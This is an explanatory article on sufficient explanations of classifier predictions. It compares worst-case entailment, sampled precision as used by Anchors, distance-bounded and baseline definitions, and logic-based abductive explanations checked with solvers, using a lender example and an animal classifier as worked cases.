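# When is an explanation of a model's prediction sufficient? Sampled precision, worst-case entailment and the standards between them

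## What does it mean for an explanation to be sufficient?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and people can learn little from their internals about why a bank turned down a particular applicant. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that explain one prediction at a time. Some of these methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. Others give a sufficient explanation, which is a small set of features presented as having values that made the rest of the input irrelevant to the prediction.

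An explanation such as "we approved the loan because your income is high" is appealing partly because it works as a rule that people can try out on other cases. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite earlier studies in which explanations of this form helped people predict a model's behaviour better than feature scores did. But the rule has to hold. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a loan explanation that fits both approved and declined applications, so it offers no insight into why the bank declined anybody. The methods differ a lot in how strictly they require the rule to hold.

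### A lender with four features

Suppose a lender's classifier uses four yes-or-no features: high income, low debt, employment and citizenship. It approves an applicant if they have high income and at least one of the other three. One applicant has all four, so the classifier approves them.

The feature space is the set of all combinations of values that the classifier could receive, whether or not any real person has that combination. It is the product of the features' domains, which here gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 points. The classifier is a function f that assigns a class to every point, and it approves seven of the 16. The instance is the input whose prediction needs explaining, here the applicant x, together with that prediction.

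The explanation "high income" names one feature, income. The features an explanation names are its fixed features, written S, and they keep the applicant's values. A completion is any input that keeps the fixed features and gives the other features any values. Fixing income leaves three features free, so there are 2³ = 8 completions. A counterexample is a completion to which the classifier gives a different prediction.

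The table lists all eight completions. Its last two columns give each one's probability among high earners, first if every combination is equally likely, and then in a made-up population where 99% of high earners are employed and the other two features are independent coin flips.

| Debt | Employed | Citizen | Decision | Features changed | Uniform probability | Population probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
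| low | yes | yes | approve | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| high | yes | yes | approve | 1 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| low | yes | no | approve | 1 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| low | no | yes | approve | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| high | yes | no | approve | 2 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| high | no | yes | approve | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| low | no | no | approve | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| high | no | no | reject | 3 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |

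The only counterexample is a high earner with high debt, no job and no citizenship. Whether it makes the explanation insufficient depends on which completions we choose to test and how many of them we allow to fail.

### Three definitions

The strictest definition tests every completion in feature space and lets none of them fail. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}:\quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

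where 𝔽 is the feature space and z_S = x_S means that z agrees with x on the fixed features. This is the entailment, or worst-case, standard. "High income" fails it, because a single counterexample is enough, however odd the person it describes.

A looser definition brings in a probability distribution D over inputs and a threshold τ:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S \,\right] \ge \tau$$

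The quantity on the left is the explanation's precision. (Many papers write δ where the formula has τ.) Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) defined this standard in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* for yes-or-no features that are independent and uniform. In that case, precision is the fraction of completions that keep the prediction the same. For "high income" it is 7/8 = 0.875. In the population where 99% of high earners have jobs, the counterexample has probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, so precision rises to 0.9975. With τ = 0.95, the explanation therefore fails under the uniform distribution but passes under the population's, although the lender's rule is the same. Anchors, a widely used method, estimates precision by sampling completions.

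The main reason to accept a rule with known exceptions is that strict explanations get long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan decision for which a strict explanation might have to fix six conditions, including citizenship, account age and time in employment. Fixing only income and debt ratio might leave a 2% chance that a matching applicant gets the opposite decision. Most people can keep two conditions in mind but may struggle with six. Koriche and colleagues also let the user choose the distribution D, which may be uniform or concentrated on inputs close to the instance.

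The remaining definition goes back to allowing no failures but tests only the completions near the instance:

$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \left( z_S = x_S \;\wedge\; \lVert z - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \right) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

Here ε is the largest distance considered, and p determines how distance is measured. For yes-or-no features, the natural distance is the number of features that changed. The lender's counterexample differs from the applicant in three features, so "high income" satisfies the definition within distance 2 but not within distance 3. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which proposed this definition, uses an example with numerical features to show how much the bound can shorten an explanation. The classifier outputs 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input to explain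 is (1, 1, 1). Over the whole feature space, an explanation must fix all three features, because any feature left free can take a value that flips the output. If the free features may move by at most 1 in total, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach at most 3 and the limit is 4.

An explanation that meets the entailment standard also meets the other two, for any D, τ and ε. The reverse holds only at the extremes. If distance is the number of changed features and ε is the total number of features, the distance standard is equivalent to entailment, as Huang and Marques-Silva note. Bassan and colleagues treat entailment as the special case of the precision standard where τ = 1, but the two are equivalent only if D gives every completion a nonzero probability. For example, if no high earner in D is unemployed, "high income" has a precision of exactly 1 even though its counterexample,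 an unemployed high earner, is still in the feature space.

If we know that high income implies employment, we can remove the points that combine high income with unemployment from feature space. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) uses domain constraints in this way. Four completions would remain, and the classifier approves all four, so "high income" would entail approval.

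Precision and distance have no such ordering. The explanation "high income" passes within distance 2 but misses τ = 0.95 under the uniform distribution. The explanation "employed" can do the opposite. Suppose 97% of employed applicants have high incomes. The model approves every employed high earner, so the explanation's precision is 0.97, which meets τ = 0.95. But it fails at distance 1, because the model rejects an applicant who differs only in having a low income.

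The completions to test can also come from a finite list, such as the lender's past applications. If nobody with high income, high debt, no job and no citizenship ever applied, "high income" has no counterexample in that list. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) gives a definition that can cover either a dataset or the whole feature space. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes sample-based explanations as rigorous with respect to the sample. They coincide with worst-case explanations when the sample is the whole feature space.

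### Testing a single completion

A much cheaper test is common in practice. It replaces every feature outside S with one preset value, called a baseline or mask, runs the classifier once and checks whether the prediction survives:

$$f(x_S;\, b_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)$$

where b is the baseline and S̄ stands for the features outside S. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, built a method called sufficient input subsets on this idea, usually with each feature's average value as the mask. They preferred the average to zero because masking with zeros moved predictions more, which suggested to them that the zeros carried information of their own.

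When the mask is a legal set of feature values, this tests only one of the possible completions. For "high income", seven of the eight possible masks give a pass. The eighth, which sets every other feature to the unfavourable value, is the counterexample. A tester who codes missing answers as "no" would reject the explanation, while one who fills in the most common answer in the population would accept it, since most high earners there are employed. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) compare baseline, probabilistic and worst-case sufficiency in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* and warn that the baseline version depends heavily on the baseline chosen. They see a case for it where a mask has an established meaning, as with language models trained with a special mask token.

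Another problem arises when a mask is not a legal value. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the reasons language models give for their own recommendations. In one task, the model recommended an advisor to a client. The researchers kept one client feature, replaced the other 17 with the word "UNKNOWN" and submitted the result three times, scoring the feature by how often the recommendation stayed the same. The repeats capture randomness in the model's output but do not add any completions. If "unknown" is not a value those features can take, the masked client may not be a completion at all.

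The choice of mask can also matter outside toy examples. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the practice of judging feature-scoring methods by masking the pixels that each method ranks highest. They compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline used for masking. They also proved that even for linear models, the methods that perform best under a zero baseline differ from those that perform best when the mask is random noise. They studied scores rather than sufficient sets, but the masking step is the same, so the same worry applies.

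Some tests for graphs and text delete the parts of the input that the explanation doesn't name. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that passing such a test is strictly weaker than being sufficient. Their example is a classifier that labels graphs without loops as "acyclic". Deleting parts of a loop-free graph can never create a loop, so the label survives every deletion, and a single node passes as an explanation.

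### Leaving out what is not needed

Naming all four features meets all of these definitions, because the applicant is then the only completion left. Weinbauer and colleagues show that this fallback exists for any classifier whose inputs all have the same size, as rows in a table do. It can fail when inputs vary in size. A review consisting only of the word "great" is positive, but the word also appears in the negative review "not great", so even the full text of the first review is not sufficient for its label. Nine of the ten molecule, protein and text datasets they examined contained conflicts of this kind.

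For tabular data, a sufficient explanation always exists, and the difficulty is finding one without unnecessary features. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) therefore defines an abductive explanation as a set S that meets the entailment standard and has no proper subset that also meets it. The second condition makes S subset-minimal.

"High income and low debt" is an abductive explanation. The classifier approves all four of its completions, and neither feature can be dropped. Without low debt, the earlier counterexample is a completion again, and without high income, the completions include applicants with low incomes, whom the lender rejects. The applicant's only other abductive explanations are "high income and employed" and "high income and citizen". The looser definitions can also require minimality. If only completions within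 distance 2 count, "high income" alone is a minimal explanation, because dropping it would admit a rejected applicant who differs in one feature.

A smallest explanation is one with the fewest features, which is a stronger requirement than subset-minimality. The lender's three abductive explanations are all smallest, with two features each. The two notions differ in an example from Bassan, Huang and Katz, where a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ holds, or if x₂ and x₃ both hold, and all three hold in the input. Fixing x₁ alone is sufficient and smallest. Fixing x₂ and x₃ is also sufficient, and neither can be dropped, so that pair is subset-minimal but not smallest. Finding a smallest explanation is generally harder because, according to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), the search has to cover all the abductive explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018)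 gives procedures for both and describes subset-minimal explanations as more relevant in practice because smallest ones are harder to compute.

Under entailment, checking subset-minimality is fairly simple. Fixing another feature only removes completions, so a sufficient set stays sufficient as it grows, and it is enough to try dropping each feature once. Precision, however, can fall when another feature is fixed. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if feature A is on or feature B is off, and the input has both on. With nothing fixed, three of the four points give 1, so uniform precision is 0.75. Fixing B at "on" lowers it to 0.5. A set can therefore miss the precision threshold when any single feature is dropped, yet still contain a smaller set that meets it. This is why Izza and colleagues, for probabilistic explanations, treat minimality under single-feature removal separately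 from subset-minimality.

A decision can also have more than one minimal explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), which calls abductive explanations sufficient reasons, defines the complete reason for a decision as all of them joined by "or". For the applicant, the complete reason is high income and at least one of low debt, employment or citizenship, which is the lender's whole rule. The complete reason is rarely this short for bigger classifiers. If a classifier takes a majority vote over 21 yes-or-no features and an input has all 21, any 11 of them form an abductive explanation, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11. Anyone who reports only one explanation has to choose which, so a lender that would prefer not to mention citizenship can cite income and employment, and the explanation will still be sufficient and minimal.

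## How does Anchors measure sufficiency by sampling, and what does its guarantee cover?

Anchors applies the precision standard to any classifier, using only its inputs and predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed it in *Anchors* as an alternative to LIME, their earlier method, which fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. LIME gives each feature a weight, but the reader can't tell how far from the input the weights still apply. In one of the paper's examples, "not" counts towards a positive prediction because the review contains "not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect the same of "not good". An if-then rule has clearer limits because it applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature-scoring methods, includes Anchors even though it produces no scores, partly because researchers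 so often use it as a baseline.

### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions that the input x meets, such as "income is high and debt is low". It is an anchor if its precision, prec(A), is at least τ under the perturbation distribution D, from which the algorithm draws its samples. A condition on a numerical feature can be a range, so a rule that includes "age 29 to 37" lets age vary within those limits.

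Usually many rules qualify. A rule that repeats every feature of x has a precision of 1, but it applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the largest coverage, which is the probability that an input drawn from D meets the rule:

$$\max_A \ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[\,\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\,\right] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The algorithm has an error chance α (δ in the paper) because it can only estimate precision. If D is uniform, the lender's rule "high income" has a coverage of 0.5, and adding "low debt" reduces it to 0.25.

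### Searching for a rule

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm can't try them all. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition per round. In the lender's first round, "high income" has a precision of 0.875 and the other three candidates have 0.5 each. The algorithm keeps "high income", but its precision is below the threshold, so the next round adds each remaining feature to it separately. All three resulting rules have a precision of 1.

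The algorithm has to estimate these numbers by running the classifier on samples. Sampling every candidate equally would waste many samples on rules that are clearly worse, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the algorithm draws an input that meets the rule, runs the classifier and scores 1 if the prediction matches the one for x, or 0 if it doesn't. The arm's average payout is the rule's precision.

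An existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, decides which arm to pull next. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. If n samples have an average score of p̂, the bounds enclose every value q that satisfies

$$n \left[\, \hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q} \,\right] \le \beta$$

where β is larger for smaller α. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when a true precision of q could easily have produced the observed average. At each step, KL-LUCB takes the rule with the highest average and, from the others, the rule with the highest upper bound. It draws one more sample for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the rival's upper bound is above the leader's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance. With probability at least 1 − α, the leader's precision is then within that tolerance of the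 best candidate's. The lender's second round shows why the tolerance matters, since no amount of sampling could separate three rules that all have a precision of 1.

The algorithm also tests the winner of each round against τ. If τ lies between the rule's two bounds, the algorithm keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound falls below τ. For a single rule checked once with α = 0.05, 59 samples that all match are enough to put the lower bound above 0.95. The search needs somewhat more because its bounds must hold for several rules at once. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper with an early version of the method, used bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality. These are much wider when precision is near 1, so the same check would take about 600 samples.

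A search that keeps only one rule per round can't undo a bad early choice, and it returns the first rule that qualifies even if another has more coverage. The published algorithm therefore uses beam search, which keeps the B most precise candidates in each round and extends all of them. It also stores the qualifying rule with the highest coverage so far and drops any candidate with lower coverage, because adding a condition can never increase coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

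Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, α to 0.05, the tolerance to 0.1 and B to 10, and left studying the effect of these choices to future work. For tables, the open-source library Alibi defaults to an α of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 and a beam width of 1, which reduces the search to the one-rule version. Seldon's *anchor base*, the reference page for the library's search code, also lists a separate stopping margin of 0.05. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) used an α of 0.6, which they describe as the method's default, so the condition on precision has to hold with a probability of only 0.4. Two anchors found with the same threshold of 0.95 can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

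The 2018 paper notes that the search always ends, because a rule that matches x exactly is a valid anchor. Such a rule may not exist when the software sorts numerical features into bins, because even a rule with a condition on every feature then lets values vary within their bins. Alibi's *Anchors*, the library's guide to the method, warns that in such cases there may be no rule that reaches the precision threshold, and the software then returns one below it. Users therefore need to check the precision reported with each rule.

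### Where the samples come from

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues build D from a validation dataset, a set of real rows kept out of training. They draw a row, overwrite the features in the rule with values that satisfy it, and leave the rest of the row unchanged. This preserves the relationships among the free features but breaks their relationship with the anchored ones.

In the lender example, suppose half of all applicants have high incomes, and 99% of high earners but only 50% of low earners have jobs. Debt and citizenship are independent coin flips. Among real high earners, the rule "high income" has a precision of 0.9975, as before. The sampler, however, combines a high income with the job status of a random applicant, who is unemployed 25.5% of the time. The rejected combination of high debt, no job and no citizenship then has a probability of 0.255 × 0.25 ≈ 0.064, so precision drops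 to about 0.936. The rule would pass at τ = 0.95 if D contained only real high earners, but it fails with the published sampler.

For text, the conditions are words that must be present. The 2018 paper describes replacing the other words with random words of the same part of speech, with words of similar meaning more likely to be chosen. The resulting sentences are as long as the original and roughly coherent. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, report that the official code didn't offer this option. By default it replaced words with the token "UNK", and it could also use the language model BERT to choose replacements. Alibi offers all three approaches. Each gives a different D, so a precision measured with one can't be used in place of a precision measured with another.

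For images, the algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and lays another image over the rest. In one example, an image classifier still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when the anchored parts of the dog appeared underwater or attached to a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that D "is quite unrealistic here" and that these perturbations can't support comparisons between images. They had already written in the 2016 paper that such samples "look nothing like real images", but argued that the explanations were more robust than those made by covering patches in grey.

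### What the guarantee covers

Anchors guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that a rule's precision under the chosen D is at least τ. The probability is over the samples, since a given rule has a fixed precision under a given D. More sampling makes the algorithm less likely to accept a rule below the threshold, but it doesn't remove the exceptions that the threshold allows, which can be up to 5% of the samples when τ = 0.95.

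The algorithm may never sample these exceptions. If D contains only real high earners, the lender's counterexample turns up about once in 400 samples, so a check that stops after 59 samples would miss it 86% of the time. Accepting "high income" would still be correct despite the counterexample, because the rule's precision is above 0.95.

The guarantee also doesn't cover other distributions or inputs that D never produces. It doesn't ensure that the rule has the largest possible coverage either, because the beam search may have dropped a rule with higher coverage. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that, on each of its benchmarks, fewer than 20% of anchors passed a sufficiency check.

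### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on simulated users. They used three datasets: *adult* (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year), *rcdv* (rearrest after prison) and *lending* (loans that turn out bad). On each, they trained a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They generated an explanation for every validation row and applied it to a separate test set. A simulated user with an anchor made a prediction only when the rule applied. With LIME, a naive user applied the explanation to every row, and a tuned user did so only above a confidence cutoff. The researchers chose that cutoff using the test set, so that the tuned user's precision would match that of anchors. The table gives average percentages.

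| Dataset | Classifier | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| adult | boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| adult | neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| rcdv | logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| rcdv | boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
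| rcdv | neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| lending | logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| lending | boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| lending | neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The guarantee doesn't cover these precisions, because they were measured on real test rows whose features the algorithm didn't overwrite. They suggest that precision under D carried over fairly well to real data, although two of the nine averages are below 95%. Individual anchors may also have done much worse than the averages.

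Coverage is low, with a typical anchor applying to about one test row in ten for the boosted trees on *adult* and about one in 90 for the neural network on *rcdv*. Showing people several anchors increases coverage if the anchors are chosen well. Ten anchors picked to cover as many validation rows as possible covered about half of the *rcdv* test set for the boosted trees. Inputs near a decision boundary can require anchors with many conditions. For one person whose predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 was 57%, the anchor needed conditions on nine of the 12 features.

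The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For *adult* and *rcdv*, they saw ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output on ten test rows. They then predicted again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They could answer "I don't know", and precision counted only the rows they predicted. In a separate task, they predicted a model's answers to questions about two images.

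On *adult*, precision was 54.8% without explanations, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. Participants took 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 28.5 seconds with LIME. On the image questions, precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

But people with anchors answered less often. On *adult*, they made predictions for 43.1% of the rows after one anchor, compared with 79.6% before seeing any explanation. By a rough estimate (precision times the share answered), they predicted about 43% of all rows correctly with the anchor and 44% before any explanation. Wrong predictions fell from about 36% of all rows to almost none. After one LIME explanation, people predicted about 61% of all rows correctly and 28% wrongly. Anchors therefore look better when a wrong prediction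 is harmful and "I don't know" is acceptable.

The advantage in precision wasn't consistent either. After one explanation on *rcdv*, LIME and anchors were about equal, at 98.1% and 97.8%. After two explanations on *adult*, precision with anchors fell to 87.4%, below LIME's 89.9%. With so few participants and only ten rows per round, differences of this size could easily be noise.

### What the theory shows for text

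Lopardo and colleagues analysed which words the method selects when the right answer is known. They assumed a classifier that uses word counts, weighted so that rarer words matter more, and a sampler that replaces words with "UNK". Because "UNK" isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word. They proved that the official sampler is equivalent to deleting each word outside the rule independently with probability one half. They studied an idealised search that considers every possible rule, keeps the shortest ones that meet the threshold and picks the most precise of those.

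Some of their results are reassuring. The idealised search never includes a word that the classifier ignores. If a classifier predicts "positive" when a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad", then for a review containing all three words, the search returns "good" alone, the shortest sufficient rule.

However, an anchor can omit a word the classifier needs if the review repeats that word often enough. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the chance that the sampler deletes all four copies is 1/16, or about 6%. This is more than the 5% that τ = 0.95 allows, so the anchor has to include "very". With five copies the chance is 1/32, or about 3%, and the anchor becomes "good" alone. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch in the official software. The shorter rule is a valid anchor because its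 precision under this D is about 0.97, even though the classifier still needs "very" just as much and any review that contains "good" without "very" is a counterexample.

The real algorithm also differs from the idealised one. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of zero in a logistic model and ran Anchors 100 times on one review. "Indie" still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. A reader shown one of those four would have wrongly concluded that the word mattered.

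For linear classifiers, the researchers proved that, under some conditions and using an approximation to precision, the idealised search adds words in order of their weight multiplied by their rarity. They compared the words this predicts with the words the software chose on three sets of reviews, measuring overlap as the number of words in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Average overlap ranged from 0.32 on film reviews to 0.69 on restaurant reviews. For reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence, it rose to between 0.59 and 0.82. They found a similar pattern in neural networks, using the model's gradient in place of the weights, but they have no proof for that case.

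Overlap is low on confident predictions because too many rules qualify. If a model would still classify a review as positive after most of its words were removed, many short rules meet the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Long documents make this worse. Lopardo and colleagues report that repeated runs on reviews averaging 133 words could produce quite different anchors for the same review and model. All of these anchors can satisfy the guarantee, so a single run can't show that the words it left out were unimportant.

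### Cost and conflicting rules

Running the classifier thousands of times is fast for small models and slow for large ones. Yu and colleagues measured average times per explanation of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees on *adult*, 61 seconds for an image classifier and 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 8B on short film reviews. Their method stores broad, imprecise rules from earlier explanations. For a new input, it retrieves a rule from a similar input, swaps in the most similar features and adds conditions until the rule reaches τ. This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds but lengthened the average rule from 4.3 to 5.4 words. The explanation someone receives can therefore depend on which inputs the system explained before theirs.

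Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other, when two anchors with different predictions apply to the same input. Explaining an exception to an anchor always creates such a conflict. If "high income" is an anchor for approval, a rejected high earner meets that rule and also has their own anchor, which predicts rejection. Ribeiro and colleagues thought conflicts unlikely, because each anchor is precise and their procedure for picking a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap.

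Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the 2018 set-up on the same three datasets with four kinds of classifier and generated anchors for the whole validation set. For each pair of anchors with different predictions, they used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any input could meet both rules. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. The share of checked pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on *rcdv* to 9.38% for logistic regression on *lending*. For boosted trees on *adult*, it was 4.03%, or 3,195 pairs.

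Siala and colleagues didn't use the procedure that picks anchors with little overlap, and the inputs their solver found may not resemble any real person. The results therefore don't directly refute the 2018 claim, which was about test inputs. But the classifier assigns each input only one class, so at least one rule in every conflicting pair has an exception.

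## What does worst-case entailment require, and how is it checked?

Under the entailment standard, a single counterexample anywhere in feature space makes an explanation insufficient. Sampling can find counterexamples, but it can't rule them out unless it covers every completion. Checking every completion is easy for the lender's rule "high income", which has only eight. An explanation that leaves 30 yes-or-no features free has more than a billion, and one that leaves an exact income free can have infinitely many. Researchers therefore prove entailment by reasoning about the classifier's internal structure, which Anchors doesn't use.

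### Prime implicants and abduction

Two groups proposed this standard for machine learning in 2018. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) treats a classifier with yes-or-no features and two classes as a Boolean function. An implicant of the function is a set of conditions that guarantees the output "yes", and it is prime if dropping any condition would break the guarantee. A PI-explanation is a prime implicant that matches the input. For a "no" decision, the method uses the function's negation.

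Their example is a university that considers an applicant's work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and the grade average. An applicant with all four in their favour has three PI-explanations: experience and good grades; experience, a first application and a passed exam; and a first application, a passed exam and good grades. An experienced first-time applicant who failed the exam and has poor grades has only one, the failed exam and the poor grades.

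To find these sets, Shih and colleagues compile the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests features in a fixed order and merges branches that always lead to the same decisions. One of their classifiers predicted the party of US House members from 16 votes. Its diagram had 630 nodes, compared with 65,536 possible voting records. The same diagram can then be used to explain the classifier's decision on any input. But Ignatiev points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* that compiling can take exponential time and space, and that each type of model needs its own algorithm.

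*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, by Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva, skips the compiling step. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the input's feature values. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of these values that, combined with a logical description of the classifier, entails the prediction. The drawback of skipping compilation is that every input needs a new computation.

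In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) describes the two perspectives as equivalent but prefers abduction because it also covers models that output a number. For those models, "the same prediction" means an output within a chosen distance of the original.

### Turning a classifier into a formula

The lender's classifier is already a short formula:

$$\text{approve} \leftrightarrow \text{high income} \wedge (\text{low debt} \vee \text{employed} \vee \text{citizen})$$

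Call the formula for a classifier M(z, c), meaning that the classifier assigns class c to input z. To check a set of fixed features S, we add two conditions to it:

$$(z_S = x_S) \;\wedge\; M(z, c) \;\wedge\; (c \neq f(x))$$

A solution gives every feature a value. The formula's first part makes this input a completion, the second makes c the class the classifier gives it, and the third requires that class to differ from the original prediction. The solutions are therefore exactly the counterexamples, so S entails the prediction exactly when the formula has no solution. For "high income", the only solution is the counterexample we already know. If we also fix low debt, the formula has no solution.

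A solver, such as the SAT solver that found the conflicting anchors, either finds a solution or proves that none exists. SAT solvers work with yes-or-no variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories, and mixed-integer solvers handle linear inequalities over real and whole numbers. Once a solver has derived that high income and low debt force approval, it can rule out all four remaining completions together instead of checking them one by one. Ignatiev notes that SAT and SMT solvers can also output a proof that others can check independently. A user then doesn't have to trust the solver, but still has to trust that the formula describes the classifier correctly.

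*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives such a formula for boosted trees. In these models, each tree adds a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement: if the tests on the path have these answers, the tree adds this number. Equations add up each class's score, and "a different prediction" means that another class scores at least as high as the original one. For numerical features, the formula has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold in the trees, such as "age below 30". All ages between two neighbouring thresholds give the same answers, so an explanation that fixes age at 34 holds for every age between the thresholds on either side of 34.

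Neural networks need a different encoding. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The encoding in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* splits the sum into a positive part y and a negative part s, and adds a yes-or-no variable z that forces one of them to zero:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + b = y - s, \qquad y, s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \Rightarrow y \le 0, \qquad z = 0 \Rightarrow s \le 0$$

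If the sum is 3, the only possibility is y = 3 and s = 0. If it is −2, then y = 0 and s = 2. Each neuron adds one yes-or-no choice, so 20 neurons can have about a million on-off patterns. The solver can usually skip most of them, but this growth is the main reason large networks are hard to check.

### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm uses these checks to find an abductive explanation. It starts with every feature fixed, which always entails the prediction. It then frees each feature in turn and runs the solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. The features that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

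Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrate this with a small animal classifier. It has seven trees, one per class, and each tree asks a single question.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 |
| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
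| mammal | milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The input is a bear, which the classifier labels a mammal with a score of 0.3115. (The 2019 paper also prints this score as 0.3615 and is inconsistent about whether the bear is venomous, but neither discrepancy changes the result.) The dataset has 17 features, and the algorithm can drop ten immediately because no tree uses them.

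It then frees "no feathers". A feathered animal would score 0.2853 as a bird, which is still below 0.3115, so there is no counterexample and the feature stays free. Next it frees "milk". The solver finds an animal with feathers and no milk, which scores 0.2853 as a bird and −0.0537 as a mammal, so the algorithm fixes "milk" again. It can drop the other five features because no other class can score above 0.2853. The explanation is "milk" alone, and the classifier labels any animal that gives milk a mammal, whatever the answers to the other six questions.

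"Milk" is also the bear's only abductive explanation. If we change only that feature, the prediction becomes amphibian, or reptile if the bear is venomous, so every sufficient set has to include it.

One pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient as it grows. If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, freeing it later, when more features may also be free, would allow the same one, so the algorithm never has to recheck a feature it kept. For the 17 animal features, it needs at most 17 solver calls, although there are 131,072 possible sets.

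The order of the deletions can change the result. For the paper's pit viper, which the classifier labels a reptile, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad has all four properties, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. None of the seven trees uses hair or teeth. Ignatiev and colleagues repaired the anchor by running the deletion algorithm with the anchor's features last, so that they were more likely to be kept. The result was "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

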